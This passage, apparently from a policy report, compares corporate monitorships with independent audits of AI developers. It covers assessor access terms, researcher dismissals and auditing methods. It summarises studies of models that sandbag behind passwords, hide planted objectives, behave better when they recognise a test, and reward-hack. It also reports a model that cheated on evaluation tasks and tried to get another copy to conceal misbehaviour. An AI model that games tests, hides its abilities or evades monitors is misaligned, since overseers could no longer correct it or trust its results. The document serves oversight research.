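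The other common argument is fairness to the employee, who may not realise that an answer could expose them to discipline or prosecution. This is a strong reason for the employee to have their own lawyer, but not for relying on the company's lawyer, whose duty is to the company. If the employee admits approving a suspicious payment, the company may want to blame them, and its lawyer could not advise both. Junior staff will rarely have their own lawyer unless the company pays for one.

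The main objection to having a company lawyer in the interview is that employees speak less freely in front of someone who reports to their employer. An analyst who is asked whether her manager overrode her alerts knows that her answer may reach the manager the same day. The lawyer also hears the monitor's questions, so later interviewees may arrive with prepared answers.

Consent decrees obtained by the Justice Department's Antitrust Division usually let the government's representatives interview staff informally or on the record, allow interviewees to bring their own counsel, and forbid the company to restrain or interfere with the interviews. The 2013 judgment against Apple over e-book prices gave its monitor similar powers. Monitors' reports usually stay confidential, so it is hard to establish how much a company lawyer's presence changes employees' answers. A reasonable compromise is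 for company counsel to attend when an employee explains how a system works, and to leave when the questions turn to pressure from managers. The monitor can agree beforehand not to ask about legal advice after counsel leaves.

### Protecting employees who talk

Keeping company counsel out of an interview does not help much if the company can later fire the employee for what they said. American whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but most were not written with monitors in mind. The Bank Secrecy Act, for example, protects employees who report violations to the government or their employer, among others, but it does not mention monitors. An employee whom Binance fired for talking to a monitor would therefore have to argue that the conversation was a protected report. A monitorship agreement can close this gap by forbidding retaliation against anyone who cooperates with the monitor.

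The company's own confidentiality rules can also discourage employees from speaking. In 2015 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that witnesses signed in internal investigations. Under the form, they could be disciplined for discussing the interview without the legal department's permission. The Commission knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from reporting to it, but it treated the threat of discipline as a violation.

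Employees also need a way to reach the monitor without asking their manager. Monitors can publish an email address or telephone number, which the monitor, not the company, should control. The monitor may pass ordinary complaints to the compliance department, but under the Morford principles it can take reports that implicate senior management directly to the government.

### OpenAI's approved list

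OpenAI's terms for its embedded assessors differ from this practice at almost every step. OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo Research may speak, although Apollo may suggest names, according to UA.News. Transluce can speak only to researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

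If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The assessors can ask to speak with people outside the list, which is useful when they know whom to ask for but does not help an employee who wants to raise something privately.

Suppose an engineer who is not on the list knows that someone switched off a monitoring tool for a week in September. She writes to a member of Apollo's team, who has to involve OpenAI before discussing it. Apollo could hardly do this without revealing that somebody has come forward, and probably who. A monitor who got the same message could meet her that evening and decide later what to tell the company.

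The list does have a legitimate purpose. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. In that pilot, held in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. The researchers had access to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. A list adds another precaution, because OpenAI can brief the people on it about what they may discuss. It also gives those people clear permission to talk.

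Anthropic has also let outsiders interview its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spoke to roughly 15 of them during an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also reviewed employee surveys and internal performance data, so it could check what people told it against other evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The study began before Anthropic's embedded evaluations and is separate from them, so it does not show what interview terms Accenture's team will get.

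### The dismissals at OpenAI

Clear permission matters at OpenAI because it dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers who later criticised the November terms. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI announced its assessors. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had earlier been a founding member of Apollo Research.

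Each of the three gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). He believes he was really dismissed for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

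In Wang's case, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email inbox for recruiting, and she says that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the department failed to do so, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

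OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), says that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company also said it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

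The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not described the violations, possibly for legal or privacy reasons. The three researchers have an interest in their own version, and they may not know everything the investigation found. Both sides could also be partly correct. Korbak and his colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so an employee could have broken a rule while sincerely trying to do the job.

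The alleged chilling effect would exist whichever account is true. The researchers' letter argues that if conduct that was normal last month now leads to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is still allowed. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* similarly argues that the remaining staff can learn little from OpenAI's denial, because a company that had retaliated would deny it too.

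The number of employees who have become more cautious is unknown. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) notes that current OpenAI staff had not commented, but that their silence could reflect fear, an instruction or a lack of knowledge. It suggests that clear rules for contact with outside safety groups, which the letter requested and OpenAI said it supported, would be an early test. The approved list is such a rule, though much narrower than the three researchers wanted.

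A monitor whose main contact lost his job could have asked the company why, interviewed him afterwards and reported any suspicion of retaliation to the government, but METR had no government agency backing it. The law also offers limited protection to AI company employees who talk to assessors. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the right authority. It does not cover reports to outside assessors such as Apollo.

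### What the attestation rule protects

OpenAI also restricts how Apollo may use what employees say. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish information based on these discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot.

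Suppose an approved engineer says that the monitoring system missed a day of activity by internal agents in June. If Apollo has the logs and finds the gap, it can publish the finding even if OpenAI objects. If it has no logs for June, it must ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo cannot report the missing day, but it can tell readers that its conclusion about the models' behaviour in internal use is weaker as a result.

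The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's careless or mistaken remark published. The engineer, for example, may have confused a gap in the monitoring with a delay in the display. The rule also lets the company check for trade secrets, and it may help staff think aloud without worrying that a stray remark will end up in the news. When OpenAI does attest to a finding, the finding is stronger because the company itself has confirmed it.

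A good monitor looks for corroboration before relying on one employee's memory, and often lets the company correct factual errors in a draft, but the company can't veto what the report says. If two analysts say that their manager told them to ignore alerts, and the manager denies it, the monitor can report both versions and say which seems more credible.

A monitor's report usually goes to the company and the government, whereas the attestation rule limits what Apollo can tell the public. Monitorship practice therefore gives little support for publishing all uncorroborated remarks, but it does support letting someone outside the company read them. A prosecutor can see what Binance's employees told the monitor even if the public never does, but no agency reviews what employees tell Apollo.

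### What the rule could suppress

The rule matters little for technical faults that Apollo can reproduce, but much more for events that left no record or that Apollo has no access to.

| What an employee tells Apollo | Can Apollo establish it independently? |
|---|---|
| Changing one setting stops the monitor from flagging agents | Probably, by changing the setting and running a test |
| The monitor missed a day of activity in June | Only if Apollo has the logs for June |
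| A manager said in a meeting to release the model before the tests finished | Rarely, unless somebody wrote it down or others who attended may speak to Apollo |
| Colleagues have stopped reporting odd behaviour because they fear dismissal | Hardly at all without private interviews or a survey |

Even a company acting in good faith would find it hard to attest to the last row. OpenAI could attest that a meeting took place, but it could hardly attest that its staff are afraid, because it may sincerely believe they are not. Yet what junior staff say in private is central evidence for a monitor judging senior management's commitment to compliance.

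The other limits on Apollo's access also make the rule more restrictive. An employee's remark may refer to a record that OpenAI has withheld or that the pilot does not cover. Apollo then can't corroborate the remark and needs OpenAI's attestation. Apollo can therefore use the exception for independently established findings only when it has access to the documents or systems needed to establish them.

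Selective attestation could mislead readers even if every published statement were true. For example, Apollo might ask twelve employees whether somebody reviews the monitor's alerts every week, and nine might say yes while three say that reviews often lapse. If OpenAI attests only to what the nine said, the report's interview evidence will look unanimous unless Apollo discloses that OpenAI refused to attest to the other three statements. Even then, readers would not know whether OpenAI refused because the three were wrong, the details were confidential or the answer was embarrassing.

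The right to disclose a refusal is still worth having. CNA reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from the public summary of their summer pilot. In its later study of Anthropic, METR could say that the company had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Those terms were not generous, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. However, a redaction rule requires the company to act to remove a statement. OpenAI's rule keeps an employee's uncorroborated statement out of the report unless the company acts to support it, so a busy legal department could suppress a finding by not answering.

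A deadline would remove that problem. If OpenAI had 14 days to attest or give a specific reason for refusing, Apollo could publish the category of reason without revealing the statement. Apollo could also send refused statements, with names removed, to the Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies to which the dismissed researchers addressed their letter. The committee is part of OpenAI, so it is a weaker check than a prosecutor, but the managers whom an employee criticised would not be the only people who knew about the statement.

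## Choosing how deeply the auditor may examine the model

A monitor who wants to know why a bank's staff approved a payment can interview them. An auditor can also ask a model why it did something, but the answer is another output of the model, and training can make it misleading. The auditor needs other ways to check the model's explanation, and the access agreement has to specify which ones the developer will allow.

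Monitorships give only limited guidance on how deeply an auditor may examine a model. If Binance's monitor doubts that the transaction-screening system works, a specialist can read the system's rules and predict which payments it will stop. Nobody can predict a large model's behaviour by reading its weights, which are also often the developer's most valuable asset. The choice between black-box, grey-box and white-box access therefore has to rest mainly on evidence from AI research.

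### The argument against testing outputs alone

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors deeper access to models, and later proposals have adopted much of its vocabulary. Until then, the publicly known audits of leading commercial models had relied mainly on inputs and outputs, and some in the industry thought that was enough. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

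Critics of audits that examine only a model's inputs and outputs object that a model accepts so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny share of them, so the results depend on which inputs the testers think of. Testers also can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations of a model's decision that rely only on its outputs are often wrong.

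The paper concludes that auditors should disclose what access they had, as evaluators also asked in their 2026 open letter, and that anyone who wants closer scrutiny should grant deeper access. The disclosure recommendation is easy to follow and hard to dispute. The case for deeper access depends on whether auditors can make good use of what they receive, and later experiments on this have had mixed results.

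### Black-box access

With black-box access, the auditor of the hospital's purchasing agent can send the agent mock orders and count the violations. The auditor can also write attacks by hand, such as a message from a supplier claiming that the hospital's lawyer has approved sharing the bids. Programs can vary such messages or reuse attacks that worked on another model.

How much this testing reveals depends heavily on a few extras. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a different paper from the GovAI one on embedded assessments, list several that still leave the model's internals closed:

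- checkpoints
- a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests
- the raw chain of thought, which is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers
- a switch that turns off the filters on inputs and outputs

An auditor who can turn off the agent's output filter and read its chain of thought can explain some clean results. If the agent never leaks a sealed bid, the auditor can repeat the orders with the filter off to see whether the filter was responsible. If the agent writes in its chain of thought that an order looks like a test, the auditor knows to give the result less weight.

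A model can recognise a test without writing that down, and the auditor may never have tried the situation that triggers a violation. Casper and colleagues note that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour. For example, an agent that favours one supplier only when an order contains a certain product code could pass thousands of ordinary tests.

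### Grey-box access

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal quantities, of which token probabilities are the easiest to use. Suppose a supplier asks the agent whether its bid is competitive, and the auditor wants to know how likely the agent is to reveal a rival's price. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (fragments of text). If a five-token reply revealing the price has token probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, the model will give that reply in about one in 1,000 such conversations.

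An auditor who could only read outputs would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once. An auditor who can also see token probabilities can calculate the risk from a single conversation. But the calculation covers only one wording, and the agent could reveal the price in many others. If the model reasons before it replies, the auditor also has to repeat the calculation over many samples of that reasoning.

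An auditor who can see token probabilities still has to think of the situation in which the agent might leak a price. The probabilities also show how likely a reply is but not why, so the auditor can't use them to distinguish a law-abiding agent from one that complies only because it has recognised the test.

Researchers disagree about what counts as grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, which Casper and colleagues treat as white-box access. Using the term in an agreement could therefore lead to a dispute, so the parties should list the permitted operations instead.

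### White-box access

An auditor with access to gradients can search for failures instead of guessing at them. The auditor starts with an order that the agent handles properly and uses the gradients to find which wording changes would most increase the probability of a leak. A program makes those changes, recalculates the gradients and repeats. The resulting message may be one that no real supplier would write, but if even this search finds no leak, that is better evidence of reliability than a clean result from hand-written orders.

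An auditor with access to the model's activations can look for signs of what the model has recognised. The auditor can train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell the activations behind honest answers from those behind deceptive ones, and run it while the agent negotiates. The auditor can also use steering, which means measuring how the activations differ between two contrasting sets of prompts, then adding or subtracting that difference while the model runs to see how its behaviour changes.

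Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. For instance, a few training examples might be enough to make the agent coordinate prices with a supplier's agent.

The auditor can use any of these methods without taking a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any process they like on a model but not copy it. The parties can therefore negotiate the depth of the tests separately from who holds the weights.

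Even complete white-box access would not settle whether the agent obeyed the law. Only deployment logs, which the next section covers, can show whether it leaked a bid last month. If the agent leaks bids only after the auditor fine-tunes it, that result shows what a customer who can fine-tune the model might make it do, not how the hospital's agent behaves. And where an offence depends on knowledge or intent, a probe's reading can at most suggest that the agent had it.

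### The EU's wording and the three Access Levels

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, a signatory may meet this standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Best practice is what model providers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce the most serious risks. The state of the art goes beyond that, to the forefront of research and governance, and more innovative processes go further still.

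The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The Code is less specific about depth of access, and its wording about best practice leaves unclear whether outsiders should see a model's activations.

Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels to fill this gap, and match each to a phrase in the Code. The lowest, AL1, gives more access than a customer gets. They reason that because the Code requires signatories to share a model's chain of thought and its least safeguarded version with outsiders who monitor it after release, evaluators who assess it before release probably need both too. AL2 combines kinds of access that developers have offered outsiders at one time or another, including fine-tuning and token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly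 feasible for developers to provide. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients.

The researchers warn that even state-of-the-art techniques may not be enough to comply. Their mapping is also their own interpretation and open to dispute. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that using activations is already state of the art for some tests. Apollo reads one appendix of the Code as giving in-house evaluators access to activations, gradients and similar data "as appropriate", and wants official guidelines on what outside evaluators should get. If an auditor cited Apollo's paper to demand activations, a developer could therefore cite the January paper to refuse. A later section covers what EU officials can do about such a refusal.

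### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence an audit can give its readers, and the level determines what access the auditor needs. The Assurance Levels cover the whole company, including its staff and its decisions about safety, whereas the Access Levels cover tests of a model's dangerous capabilities.

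| Level | Access to the model | Records and staff | Duration | The authors' view in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, raw chain of thought, a helpful-only version and filters that can be switched off | Outline of training topics, the model's standing instructions, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | EU "best practice" |
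| AL2 | Adds token probabilities, control over sampling, filter responses and fine-tuning | Adds detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | EU "state of the art" |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | Adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |
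| AAL-1 (limited assurance) | Black-box, with checkpoints, chain of thought and filters that can be switched off | Written statements from the company, interviews with key staff | A few weeks | Achievable now |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Grey-box, with safeguards that can be removed | Safety documents, decision records, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Months | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | White-box, for all models | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | Several years | Possibly early 2027 |
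| AAL-4 (very high) | Weights and training data, with logs that reveal tampering | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Continuous | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. The hospital's auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the agent leaks bids. Such an audit can catch obvious faults but not deliberate concealment.

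At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's internal tests and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use. The auditor could then tell the hospital that the developer's tests of the agent were sound and covered the version the hospital runs, but would still have to assume that the sampled material was representative.

AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for auditors who assume the company is actively trying to deceive them, as inspectors under an arms control treaty might.

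Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most advanced AI systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2 but doesn't meet its other requirements. Apollo may speak only with selected researchers, and its published terms don't mention records of how managers decided to release a model.

The scales are useful shorthand, and both rightly treat time and information as part of access. Ten days with full activations may be worth less than two months with a good interface and clear documentation. But a single level can hide large gaps. A developer could provide AL3 model access and AL1 information about training, a mixture that Charnock and colleagues accept. A public report should therefore describe each part of the access rather than give only the level.

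### METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol

For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had more access than a customer but less than white-box access. OpenAI let METR use the final model and a "railfree" version that lacked the usual safeguards, both through an interface. It also provided the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. Under the taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues, this is still black-box access because METR received no token probabilities or activations.

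METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

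The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400) if METR discarded those attempts. METR didn't regard any of these figures as robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgment partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

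METR was more positive about what it learned of the model's behaviour. OpenAI shared internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this. It also welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, since a model that loses reward for stating bad intentions may learn to stop stating them. An auditor who relies on the chain of thought should therefore ask the developer to confirm in writing that it follows this practice.

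If later models misbehaved less, METR could not tell whether they had improved or had learned to evade monitoring. METR said that distinguishing the two is impossible in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because it requires deep access to internal systems. METR's agreement with OpenAI also gave the company the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

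### What experiments with planted faults show

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025 Anthropic ran such a test with a model trained to conceal its objective, which was to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring (reward hacking). Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026). The teams had different access to the model, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

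Anthropic later repeated the game with AI agents, which researchers can restart as often as they like. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When a second process pooled the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42%. The most useful tools were those for examining the model's internals and one that searched its training data by meaning, which supports outside-the-box access as well as white-box access. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability.

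Some faults are much easier to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's usual auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not trained to hide it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

#### The British sandbagging game

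Researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute designed a harder game around sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. This matters for a lawfulness audit because an agent that hides its ability to coordinate prices would pass a test meant to detect that ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers.

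In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly judging all three honest models to be sandbaggers. The builders had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, which defeated the black-box methods. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

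In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the auditors still got only two of the five right.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it was there. An auditor who mainly wants to know what an agent can do may not need the proof. But only one team examined these models, and the builders planted the sandbagging directly. A model that learned to sandbag during normal training might be easier or harder to catch.

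#### AuditBench

Black-box tools did better in the most extensive comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in AI models, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

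With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tools had a helper model write many varied prompts for an unusual way of questioning the target:

| Black-box tool, with a helper model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The target continues raw text, without the format of a chat | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the beginning of the target's reply | 51.6% |

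White-box tools helped with some models but never matched these results on average. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the type of model that was easiest to audit. Steering the models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

One planted behaviour shows why the black-box tools did well. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped to find this. But when the auditing agent made one of these models write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditing agent could then compare how the model treated them with how it treated other users. Similarly, an AI purchasing agent trained to favour one supplier might keep naming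 that supplier when asked to invent orders.

These results weaken the claim that auditors always need white-box access, but they don't show that ordinary access is enough. The public version of a chatbot may not let an auditor write the start of its reply or remove the chat format, so the agreement would have to provide for both. Only the black-box tools had a helper model, and without one they did no better than chat. The white-box tools read or steered activations, but none used gradients to search for attacks or fine-tuned the model, although fine-tuning was the most effective method in the British game. A human expert might also use the internal evidence better than the AI agent did.

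Some models were hard to audit with any tool. When the builders planted a behaviour through example conversations and then directly penalised the model for confessing to it, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor with full access to activations could still find nothing in a model trained this thoroughly to conceal something, so the auditor's report should not treat a lack of findings as proof that the model has no hidden behaviour.

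### Leaks, costs and immature tools

Developers mainly worry that deeper access may help someone copy or attack the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and some of its design. Activations and gradients give a dishonest auditor more ways to reconstruct parts of it. A version of the model without safeguards could help with a cyberattack, and a list of prompts that defeat a filter would be valuable to criminals.

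The developer can reduce these risks by keeping the model on its own servers and letting the auditor run tests through a controlled interface. A later section covers secure rooms and encrypted testing. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably make the risks manageable, and that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks. They are less confident that some encrypted methods are practical, since these are still slow for large models.

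Deeper audits also cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. The developer also has to assign engineers to support the auditors and may have to delay a release. A small developer whose agent only drafts purchase orders may find this expense hard to justify.

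A more fundamental objection is that interpretability methods are immature. AuditBench's agent gained little from two well-known ways of decoding activations, and the British auditors' probes raised false alarms. A developer could reasonably ask why it should expose sensitive data to methods that may mislead the auditor. But this objection applies mainly to reading activations, and is much weaker against fine-tuning, which fully restored the sandbagging models' performance, and against token probabilities, which auditors can use without interpreting the model's activations.

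### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's case for deeper access, published in May 2026 with Brundage's institute AVERI, focuses on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Apollo argues that black-box tests for deception are losing their value because models increasingly show evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, and may behave better when they notice they are being tested. Apollo earns its income from testing for deception, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it supports its argument with experiments.

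In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that suspicion of a test affected the model's behaviour, because the researchers changed the suspicion themselves. They did this by editing text, so an auditor with a suitable interface could repeat the experiment without seeing the model's activations.

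Editing text doesn't work if the model recognises a test without writing about it. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which tools for reading activations detected a 6.5% rate of unspoken evaluation awareness, compared with 0.8% for verbalised awareness. Anthropic's later system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Mythos 5 also says that evaluation awareness is significant and not always verbalised. It adds that this model's reasoning is denser and harder to interpret than earlier models', which makes raw chain of thought somewhat less useful to an auditor.

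Anthropic has also used steering to test how much this awareness affects behaviour. Its researchers suppressed the activations associated with recognising a test in Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever sets the model up, and limited effects elsewhere.

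Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real life than its tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would also do this with real users, and the suppression removed a useful defence. thezvi thought it should not be very hard to find out which interpretation is right.

The hospital's auditor would face the same ambiguity. Suppose the agent leaks bids in 2 of 500 mock orders, and in 20 of 500 when the auditor steers its activations to suppress its recognition of tests. The increase might mean that the agent behaves worse with real suppliers than in tests, or that the steering damaged its ability to spot a suspicious request. The auditor could repeat the orders with an unrelated change of similar strength to the activations. If that caused just as many leaks, general damage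 would be the more likely cause. The auditor could also compare the test results with deployment logs.

The effects so far don't justify Apollo's advice that evaluators should always assume evaluation awareness has materially affected a black-box test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. The o3 result shows the effect can be much larger in another model. However, most of the reassuring evidence comes from a developer examining its own models with tools that outsiders usually don't have, so an auditor with only black-box access cannot check Anthropic's conclusion.

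### Deciding what to request

Apollo's most useful recommendation for an access agreement is that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own safety tests relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that something else works as well. For instance, developers that have built a way to suppress evaluation awareness should let auditors use it. They have already judged the tool useful, so they can hardly object that the method is too immature.

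Parity would also let an auditor check the company's work, as a monitor does before relying on a company's internal audit. Binance's monitor may use the company's own studies only if it is confident in their quality, which means checking how the company did them. An auditor who receives only Anthropic's or OpenAI's published steering results has a summary of the internal audit but cannot repeat it.

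A small developer may have no such tools, in which case parity would give the auditor very little. Apollo also wants evaluators to have, at minimum, raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations. That list is reasonable for loss-of-control tests of the most capable models, but the evidence supports asking for less at first when auditing the hospital's purchasing agent. The auditor could begin with the unfiltered model, its raw chain of thought, token probabilities, and permission to edit the model's reasoning and write the beginning of its replies. If the auditor then needed to know whether the agent was hiding an ability, the next step would be fine-tuning on the developer's servers.

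Activations are worth requesting when the claim under audit concerns concealment, or when simpler tests produce results the auditor can't explain. The agreement should allow for this request from the start, because the developer may need weeks to build the interface and the auditor will discover the need only halfway through the work.

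## Getting training data, deployment logs and incident records

Tests show what a model can do and might do, but an auditor needs training and usage records to find out whether the hospital's purchasing agent has already broken the law and whether its developer knew. Corporate monitors rely on similar material, mainly transaction records and internal audit files. A bank's records are usually easier to obtain because American law requires banks to keep most of them for five years, in forms that examiners know well. AI developers largely decide what to log and when to delete it.

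### What each record can show

| Record | What it helps establish | What it can miss | Closest equivalent in a monitorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and reward rules | What training taught or rewarded | What the model actually learned | Staff training materials and bonus plans |
| Checkpoints and training transcripts | When a behaviour appeared | Whether it continued in real use | Internal audits of the same branch over several years |
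| Deployment logs | What the agent did | Actions outside the logged systems | Transaction records |
| Monitoring alerts and incident files | What the developer knew and how it responded | Whatever nobody noticed | Suspicious-transaction alerts and internal audit files |

An auditor can find a problem in the reward rules before running any tests. Suppose that in training the purchasing agent earned one point for every 1% it saved, and lost ten points whenever an automated checker caught it leaking a sealed bid. If the checker caught one leak in 20, each leak lost the agent half a point on average, so leaking raised its expected score whenever it saved more than an extra 0.5%. A monitor would have the same concern about a bonus plan that paid bank staff for each new account and rarely penalised them for skipping identity checks.

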